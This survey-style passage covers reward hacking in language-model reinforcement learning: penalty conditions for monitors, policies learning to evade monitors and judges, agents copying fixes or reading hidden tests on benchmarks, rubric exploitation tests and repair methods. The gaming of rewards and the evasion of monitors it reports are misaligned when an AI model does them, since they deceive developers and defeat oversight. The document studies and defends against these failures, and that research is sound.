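Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high late in training while clean passes fell sharply. A developer watching only the test results would have missed the decline.

The 20-point rise in clean passes came from an increase in unflagged attempts, from 62% of the total without the monitor in training to 99% with it. About 65% of unflagged attempts passed without the monitor and about 61% with it, so the rise doesn't mean that the policy became much better at honest work. This comparison is rough, because the policy trained without the monitor may have worked honestly mainly on easier tasks.

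### Checking the monitor's labels

The monitor that penalised the policy also determined which passes counted as clean. A pass that uses a type of shortcut the monitor misses therefore counts as clean, while a legitimate pass counts as an exploit if the monitor flags a harmless look at the project's history. The Qwen Team reports no separate check of these labels, such as human verdicts on a sample of flagged and unflagged attempts.

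The total pass rate, which doesn't depend on the monitor, fell by 7.7 points. This is consistent with the policy no longer using shortcuts that had worked, but it can't show how many flags were correct.

*hacktrace* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, with a reward of 1 for passing the visible tests minus a penalty proportional to a monitor's score. Honest passes that also satisfied a hidden check, which played no part in the reward, made up 16% to 17% of attempts with either of two monitors and 3% to 6% without a penalty.

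Another run shows why the check has to be separate. Its penalty came from a simple monitor based on word frequencies. At first, the monitor scored a random shortcut above a random honest attempt 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had fallen to 14%. Shortcuts made up 46% of the passing attempts, and the monitor gave 339 of the 344 shortcuts a score below 0.5. A developer relying on this monitor would have concluded that cheating had almost stopped. The hacktrace monitor, which that run did not use for training, flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

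### When a penalty deters

Whether a penalty works depends on how much the shortcut gains and how well the monitor separates shortcuts from honest work. Suppose that passing earns a reward of 1 and that every flagged attempt loses L, whether or not it passes. Let s be the success rate by shortcut and h the success rate by honest work. The monitor flags a share d of shortcuts and, by mistake, a share f of honest attempts. The average rewards are

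shortcut: s − dL

honest work: h − fL

The shortcut stops paying when s − dL is less than h − fL, which means

L > (s − h) ÷ (d − f)

provided that d is greater than f. If d and f are equal, the penalty costs both kinds of attempt the same and changes nothing. If f is greater, a larger penalty makes the shortcut more attractive.

For example, suppose shortcuts average a reward of 0.9 before penalties and honest attempts average 0.6, and the detector flags 80% of shortcuts and 5% of honest attempts. The penalty must exceed (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.4 for honest attempts to average a higher reward. At exactly 0.4, both average 0.58. With a penalty of 1, shortcuts average 0.1 and honest attempts 0.55.

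False alarms also limit how large the penalty can be. An attempt that does nothing earns 0 and, if the monitor never flags it, loses nothing. Honest work beats doing nothing only if h − fL is greater than 0, so L must be less than h ÷ f. In the example, that limit is 12, which leaves plenty of room. But a suitable penalty exists only if

d ÷ f > s ÷ h

The monitor's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate must exceed the shortcut's success rate divided by h, the success rate of honest work. This is difficult on hard tasks, where h is close to 0. If honest work succeeds 2% of the time and the shortcut 90%, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can't meet the condition even if it detects every shortcut. Any penalty large enough to deter the shortcut would then make doing nothing better than attempting the task honestly.

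The penalty also has to be large enough on each prompt, because GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt. A penalty that is large enough on average can still leave the shortcut with a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt on the hardest tasks.

### Testing the condition

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide data for testing this. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model interfere with the grading of its own attempts, and repeated each setting ten times. A pass earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. The penalty for a flagged attempt was usually 3 points, equal to the reward for passing (L = 1).

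The researchers simulated some of their monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them. With 10% reversed, a successful shortcut earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. Honest work, which succeeded about 35% of the time when exploitation began to spread, earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points.

The other two monitors were realistic ones, a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity while the policy writes. The table applies the condition to each monitor, using its accuracy before training and assuming that shortcuts always pass and honest work passes 35% of the time.

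| Monitor | Shortcuts flagged | Honest attempts flagged | Penalty needed (pass = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.63 |
| Simulated, 50% accurate | 50% | 50% | None is enough |
| Judge (Qwen3-235B) | 67.3% | 3.5% | 1.02 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 51% | 9.6% | 1.57 |
| Probe, strict threshold | 13% | 0.8% | 5.33 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 88% | 39.7% | 1.35 |

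With a penalty of 1, the condition predicts that the probe will fail at every threshold and that the judge will roughly break even. Most runs with the standard probe or the judge did end in exploitation. Wong and colleagues also found that penalties of 0.5, and monitors set to flag very little, did not reduce exploitation at all. Larger penalties and looser thresholds suppressed it better.

Very large penalties caused the problem that the upper limit predicts. In one version, the penalty was proportional to the probe's score, so honest attempts were penalised too. With the penalty weight at twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that were simply wrong, and many made no attempt at the problem. Collapse was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in 670 runs, and two of those cases were not caused by a monitor's penalty.

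The condition fails in one case. The simulated monitor with 70% accuracy should have needed a much larger penalty than the judge, but it suppressed exploitation at least as well. Its errors were random, so the policy couldn't learn which shortcuts it would miss. The judge's errors followed patterns. In three runs that the researchers examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, so the values of d and f measured beforehand no longer described the policy's attempts.

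A stronger judge can remain more effective during training even if it is no more accurate at the start. GLM 5.1 initially flagged 67.0% of shortcuts and 4.2% of honest attempts, almost the same rates as Qwen3-235B. But policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the monitor solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for policies trained with Qwen3-235B. Using a second language model as an auditor offers limited protection. Three judges that had played no part in training lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the attempts that had reduced Qwen3-235B's accuracy.

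The main objection is that penalising exploits that a monitor detects can teach a policy to hide them. Wong and colleagues reply that developers should choose monitors for robustness as well as accuracy, and still design the task carefully.

Easier tasks also reduced exploitation. With problems that the untrained model solved 49% of the time instead of 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in exploitation fell from 100% to 60%, and exploitation began about 70 steps later on average. A shortcut has less advantage over the other attempts in its group when many honest ones already pass.

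Penalties may also protect behaviour outside the training tasks. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a large model that learned to exploit its training tasks could become misaligned more generally. Using correct labels to penalise exploits helped limit this broader misalignment. Developers rarely have correct labels for every exploit, so the result shows what a nearly perfect monitor could do.

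### Penalties and screening

A developer can screen out flagged attempts instead of penalising them, so that they affect neither the group average nor the policy update. Screening avoids penalising honest attempts that were flagged by mistake, but it also gives the policy no training signal against shortcuts.

Suppose four of eight attempts take a shortcut and pass, and the monitor flags three of them. Of the four honest attempts, one passes and three fail, and the monitor flags none. The table shows the resulting advantages.

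| Attempt | No monitor | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged shortcut (3) | +0.77 | −0.58 | −1.12 | No effect |
| Missed shortcut (1) | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.44 | +1.22 |
| Honest success (1) | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.44 | +1.22 |
| Honest failure (3) | −1.29 | −0.58 | +0.16 | −0.82 |
| Average of the four shortcuts | +0.77 | 0 | −0.48 | +0.31 |

Here the condition gives a break-even penalty of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 1, at which the shortcuts have an average advantage of zero. A penalty of 2 discourages them. Screening reduces the encouragement of shortcuts but doesn't reverse it, because the missed shortcut still earns full reward and the other three aren't penalised.

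Screening was unreliable even with perfect labels. Wong and colleagues screened out every attempt that met their definition of exploitation, and 4 of 10 runs still ended in exploitation. The definition covered only attempts that exploited the flaw without solving the problem. When the policy tried the exploit and also solved the problem, the attempt stayed in the group and earned full reward, so the policy still learned to try the exploit. A monitor used for screening should therefore flag attempted exploits as well as successful ones, even if this produces more false alarms.

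In a second environment, the policy answered patients' questions, and the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The researchers first tried a penalty based on a probe, but it had no effect. The probe caught 18% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. They then lowered its threshold, which raised these rates to 75% and 48%, and switched to screening and easier questions. Exploitation fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the flawed reward, and medical accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. At the lower threshold, a penalty would have punished about half of the good answers, while screening only left them out of the update.

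Wong and colleagues recommend screening when the monitor is a probe. Screening offered no benefit with a judge in the programming environment, so the choice depends on the monitor as well as the false-alarm rate.

### A penalty on single steps

A penalty on a whole attempt also discourages the useful steps in it. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, penalise individual steps instead. Their policy solves coding tasks in stages, such as reproducing a bug and checking the fix. Each attempt gets +1 or −1 for the final tests, and each stage adds or subtracts a smaller amount depending on whether it reached its goal:

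step reward = test result + c × stage result

Here the stage result is +1 or −1, and c is 0.5 if the attempt passes the tests and 0.2 if it fails. A language model assigns some stage results, and the policy can mislead it with busywork that looks like progress.

Six rules against pointless steps, such as needless repetition, help prevent this. A program checks the rules, so no judge has to interpret the step. If a step breaks a rule, its reward becomes −1 unless it was already lower.

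| Final tests | Stage goal | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reached | +1.5 | −1 |
| Pass | Missed | +0.5 | −1 |
| Fail | Reached | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fail | Missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is largest where busywork would otherwise earn the most. Following the rules never adds reward, so the policy can't collect points by taking many harmless steps. The stage rewards and the guard apply only when none of a group's attempts pass or at least 75% do. In other groups, the reward depends only on the test results.

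Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-9B for 30 steps with and without the guard, keeping everything else the same. The model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training, 49.4% after training without the guard and 56.0% after training with it. The model trained without the guard repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, while the one trained with the guard almost never repeated them. The model trained without the guard also made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with it.

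This is good evidence that the guard improved the work itself, because the benchmark's tests measured the gain without using the guard. But Wang and colleagues give only one score for each version, so the 6.6-point difference could partly reflect variation between training runs. The guard also covers only the faults that its six rules describe.

The researchers also checked the stage rewards separately. A language model reviewed 5,912 of them and flagged 4.84% as wrong. The researchers then inspected 180 of the model's verdicts, which also covered other parts of the labelling, and found one mistake.

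### Penalising a fault or repairing the reward

A penalty can suppress an exploit without fully restoring the behaviour that a sound reward would have produced. Wong and colleagues tested this with short biographies of famous people. Their sound reward gave equal weight to detail (the number of factual claims, up to 15), correctness (the share of claims that a source supports) and writing quality. The flawed reward doubled the weight of detail, which led the policy to invent facts. They then added a judge-based penalty to the flawed reward. An improved version used a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier subjects.

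| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Double weight, first penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved penalty | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The flawed reward had the same effect as the medical rubrics that mostly rewarded inclusion. The first penalty did not help. The improved penalty stopped the exploitation, as the researchers defined it, and restored writing quality to the level reached with equal weights. But only 32% of claims were correct, compared with 49% when the reward was never flawed.

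## Testing and revising the checks

A penalty may not undo all the damage from a flawed reward, so it is worth looking for flaws before training. A developer can find many by scoring a few attempts whose quality they already know.

### Five attempts to score before training

The table shows scores for five prepared attempts at each example task. The duration score is the gated share of that task's 42 tests, one of which checks the exact error message for "abc". The headache score comes from a judge that reads each criterion literally, using the original four-line rubric, which has a maximum of 8 points.

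| Prepared attempt | Duration task | Score | Headache task | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Unchanged library | 0 | Blank answer | 0 |
| Reference solution | The maintainers' fix | 1 | Explains the blood-pressure risk and suggests paracetamol | 8 |
| Wrong | Stores the answers for the two tested durations | 1 | Makes both good points, then advises doubling the lisinopril | 8 |
| Correct, different form | Works, but rewords the message for "abc" | 0 | Says ibuprofen can make lisinopril work less well, and suggests paracetamol | 3 |
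| Correct, padded | The fix plus a rewrite of an unrelated function | 1 | Both good points plus three paragraphs on migraine | 8 |

A sound reward gives full marks to the reference solution and to the correct solution in a different form. The padded solution should score no higher than the reference, and lower if the padding makes it worse. The wrong solution and the empty attempt should both score clearly below these three. A wrong solution may score higher than an empty one if it completes part of the task, but not if it does harm. The last three rows show faults in both rewards.

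**Empty attempt.** If an attempt that does nothing scores high, the reward gives credit for inaction. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested a do-nothing agent on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. In some airline tasks, the right action is to refuse a refund, and the grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed. A newer benchmark, *MultiVerse* (2026), passes this check. An agent that sent one uninformative reply and used no tools failed all 397 of its tasks.

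If the reference solution loses marks, the environment may be broken, a test may be unstable, or a criterion may require something that a good solution doesn't need. Rajan had to leave out one of the first 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks because its reference solution failed in the test setup.

If a wrong solution scores high, the individual verdicts show whether the judge made a mistake or, as in the headache example, the rubric lacks a check.

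Wrong solutions can come from failed attempts or from a model told to cheat, and a stronger attacker finds more. Rajan also made some without a language model by corrupting the reference solution's output, for example by scaling values, adding noise, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. This method suits scientific tasks, where the grader checks numbers or tables. Of 40 graders, 35 accepted no clearly wrong output, four accepted outputs that were too inaccurate, and one accepted a table with its key values missing. Rajan's cheating agents had not broken any of the five graders that failed, so the two methods find different weaknesses.

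If a correct solution that differs in form from the reference scores low, the checks follow the reference too closely. A second solution that an expert has accepted works best for this test, because a reworded copy of the reference may share the details that the checks wrongly require.

**Padded solution.** If padding raises the score, training will probably produce more of it. In the edit test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding correct material that no criterion asked for raised the ordinary sum in all four subjects, by 10.8 to 22.7 points out of 100. A tie between the padded and unpadded solutions is less serious, but it means the reward doesn't encourage brevity.

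### Stress tests on impossible tasks

Wrong answers are especially tempting when a question demands a conclusion that the evidence can't support. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 such tasks in *ImpossibleRubrics*. One asks for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, as a single percentage, but the supplied documents report no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave up to 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", even though a lack of trials doesn't mean the probability is zero. An answer that gave this figure scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents contain no such probability scored 36.

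The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents.
2. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. A judge scores this answer and an honest answer prepared in advance.
4. A verifier checks the attacker's answer against a list of permitted and forbidden claims.

The rubric counts as exploited if the attacker's answer breaks the rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

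Qin and colleagues tested eleven rubric-writing models. The attacker exploited 8% to 26% of their rubrics on 150 tasks, and 36% to 98% on 45 tasks selected for being difficult. On those 45 tasks, it succeeded 64% of the time against a crude rubric that simply rewarded decisive answers, and more often than that against the rubrics from seven of the eleven models. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from detailed criteria which false claims to make.

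Rubrics based on the lists of permitted and forbidden claims were never exploited on the 45 tasks. But the verifier used the same lists, so the result isn't independent evidence that the rubrics are sound.

Asking for penalties helped only partly. When Qin and colleagues told three models to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, exploitation fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Chance could easily explain the first two falls.

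The measured rate also depends heavily on the verifier. Three verifiers produced rates of 33%, 76% and 67% with the same rubrics, answers and scores. A developer comparing rubrics should therefore use the same verifier throughout.

A rubric that an attacker can exploit may still be useful under weaker optimization pressure. On 18 of the hard tasks, Qin and colleagues had a model write five answers without seeing the rubric, then picked the one with the highest rubric score. The chosen answer broke the rules on five tasks (27.8%), compared with 44.4% for a random choice. On those five tasks, the model had written no honest answer. Reinforcement learning applies more pressure than choosing among five answers, so this result doesn't show that the rubrics would resist exploitation in training.

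### What to record during training

During training, the policy will produce attempts that nobody thought to include when testing the checks. A single reward curve can hide what is changing, so it helps to record several measurements separately.

| Record | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative checks, separately | More wanted properties, but also more faults | Gains on positive checks outweigh the penalties |
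| Length | Steady growth, or many answers at the limit | The reward pays for extra material |
| Stronger judge's score | Falls while the training judge's score rises | The policy exploits the training judge |
| Comparison without the rubric | Judges prefer the untrained model's answers | The rubric omits something important |

For coding tasks, the first row means reporting separate pass rates for fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. The share of empty patches should appear beside them, because a policy that submits only empty patches would still pass the pass-to-pass tests.

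Yang and colleagues, who developed Rubric Dropout, show why a second judge is useful. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy's answers to a separate medical benchmark. Claude costs about 20 times as much, so they couldn't afford to have it grade every training attempt. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. If Claude were just consistently stricter, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

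The decline can start much sooner. In medical runs from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps under the ordinary sum. Checking only the final model, or only every few hundred steps, would miss the best checkpoint.

A stronger judge that reads the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem only because they also had judges compare answers without the rubric. Such comparisons need more than one judge because judges can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. When judges disagree this much, people need to read a sample of the answers.

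Length is a useful warning sign, but limiting it may not solve the problem. Halving the length limit in medicine made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. The self-internalization gap is another signal that takes little compute, since it needs no judge.

### Exploitation and weak graders

Reading attempts that scored well can show whether they deserved to. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent didn't properly solve the task. An unearned pass counts as exploitation only if the record shows three things:

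- **Mechanism:** the agent bypassed or manipulated the evaluation, or misrepresented its work.
- **Intent:** it knowingly chose to do so, unless the act is deceptive in itself.
- **Relevance to the grade:** the act affected the grade or the submitted answer, or was meant to.

In one case of exploitation, an agent asked to write tests for a project downloaded the project's own version of the test file and copied details from it. Another agent wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the rubric required an existing one. Both passes were unearned, but Luo and colleagues attribute the second to a weak grader because nothing showed that the agent was trying to fool it.

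The distinction affects the fix. If the model is exploiting a shortcut, the developer should close it or penalise its use. For the misplaced tests, the developer should make the grader check where the tests are, or drop the location requirement if it doesn't matter.

Luo and colleagues used a program to search each record for suspicious actions. A language model then classified the attempt, a second model challenged the verdict, and another model settled disagreements. To check the verdicts, two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts themselves. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic verdict matched theirs on all 31. They disagreed on the other eight, which shows that the boundary is sometimes unclear even to people.

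On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, exploitation became much more common and then fell sharply. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one exploiting pass. It includes only tasks that every compared model from the same company passed or, for the two newest models, tasks that both the newer model and its predecessor passed.

| Company | Earlier model | Next model compared | Newest model |
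|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Most of the final drop came from agents no longer copying fixes from a project's history. The runs differed in whether agents could access that history or the internet, so the models' own behaviour may explain only part of the change.

### Testing a repair

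Developers usually repair a weak test by adding one that the wrong solution fails. Rajan had a language model write such tests for SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran them on the reference solutions. The reference solutions failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some of those 65 tests imported code from the wrong place, and one expected the opposite of the documented behaviour. Adding these tests to a reward would have penalised correct fixes.

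Asking another model to check the repairs wasn't reliable either. This model judged whether each test would block a particular wrong patch. Rajan could check 61 of the approved tests by running them, and only 31 worked. Another 14 failed on the reference solution, and 16 passed on both the reference and the wrong patch. Even when Rajan first screened out tests that failed on the reference, the judge was wrong about 16 of 42. In the run without this screening, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight weak tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

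Errors in the repair software can be just as misleading. One of Rajan's scripts skipped any part of a patch that didn't fit the code and ran the tests anyway. Rajan changed it to stop with an error unless the whole patch applied.

Automatic repair worked much better with these checks in place. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith training data, Rajan's system produced a test that passed on the reference and failed on the wrong fix. A developer should also run new tests on a correct solution written differently from the reference, because a test can meet both of Rajan's conditions and still be too strict. In the duration task, a new test might require "1h1h" to produce an error just because the maintainers' code produces one.

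A repair meant to close a shortcut needs a different test, one that includes new attempts as well as a replay of the old exploit. The replay shows whether the old route still works, but an agent may find another. In one case from Luo and colleagues, a repair stopped agents from reading a hidden test through the project's history. The old exploit no longer worked, but in one of seven new attempts, an agent found a second copy of the test elsewhere. After the researchers removed that copy, no new attempt reached the hidden test, and one solved the task honestly.

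New attempts also show whether the task is still solvable. In another case, three models had downloaded a robot description from different websites instead of reconstructing it. Luo and colleagues blocked all internet access, and only one of nine new attempts passed. That attempt was an honest solution, so the task was still usable, though much harder.

### Repairing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar cycle for rubrics. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria remain intact. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

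A rubric might check only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the rubric also needs a check for that error.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly from the question favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and RubricArmor reached 77.1%. When the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer, RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, this version did worse than the unrepaired rubrics, which suggests that repairs for imagined defects can penalise good answers.

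RubricArmor added few criteria (on one benchmark, the average rose from 4.36 to 4.66 per rubric), so most of the improvement probably came from better criteria. In training, its rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures across three models. If the judge that confirms defects makes a mistake, the result can still be a bad repair, and the acceptance rule doesn't require a test on a known good answer.

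### Revising a rubric during training

A rubric repaired in advance may not cover the mistakes that a policy learns later. Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, therefore alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. After each stage of training, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It keeps these changes small enough that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one.

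MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". It accepts a new wording only if the change improves agreement with a panel of judges on held-out answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. This guards against adapting the rubric to whatever the policy already does.

The method also changes the scoring. For each criterion, the judge rates whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports the answer. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three ratings, so a vague answer can't earn full credit by sounding appropriate.

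With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric scored 78.4% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, compared with 72.4% for GRPO with a fixed judge. On the harder part of HealthBench, it scored 13.0 compared with GRPO's 10.6. Keeping the criteria and weights fixed lowered MetaRubric's HealthBench score by 3.2 points, to below GRPO's. Revising them therefore seems to help, but Fan and Yoon trained each version only once.

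Training a new policy with the final rubric recovered only 5% of the improvement over the untrained model on HealthBench. A rubric adapted to the mistakes of a late-stage policy may be less useful for a policy early in training, though the lack of further rubric revisions during this run may also have contributed.

### Hiding criteria at random

Rubric Dropout leaves the wording alone and hides some criteria at each training step. Yang and colleagues usually hid 30% or 50%, chosen at random, and always kept at least three. All attempts at the same prompt face the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable:

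reward = weight of visible criteria met ÷ total weight of visible criteria

Dropout hides criteria at random, which is meant to stop a trick aimed at one criterion from raising the reward at every step. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden. One answer leads its group's average by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another has the same lead from four criteria worth 1 point each. With dropout, both leads average 2 points, but the first switches between 0 and 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation.

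The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over steps 400 to 600. "Wrongly credited" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine: stronger judge's score | Medicine: wrongly credited | Science: stronger judge's score | Science: wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
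| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The largest gain was 7 points, in science. Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In medicine, the best score at any point was 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria hidden, so stopping training at the right time would have worked almost as well. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. Hiding 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly lower score than hiding none.

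Similar criteria weaken the effect, because one can keep rewarding a trick while the other is hidden. If two criteria measure the same thing and each is independently hidden 50% of the time, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Hiding them as a pair raises this to 50%. This variant, Block Dropout, further improved the stronger judge's score in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

### Comparisons with added negative criteria

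None of these four papers directly compares its method with adding negative criteria to the same rubric. Yang and colleagues say that Rubric Dropout avoids the work of writing negative criteria, but they compare it only with the ordinary reward and a reweighting method. RubricArmor is compared with other ways of writing rubrics, and MetaRubric with other training algorithms. MetaRubric's PubMedQA rubrics already contained three negative criteria each. *ImpossibleRubrics* comes closest, with its instruction to penalise overclaiming, but it didn't train a policy.

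Two methods from earlier sections have a comparison of this kind. FORK did far better than adding two general criteria against errors and padding. ProRubric did only slightly better than the ordinary sum with one added criterion, and combining ProRubric with that criterion worked better than either alone.
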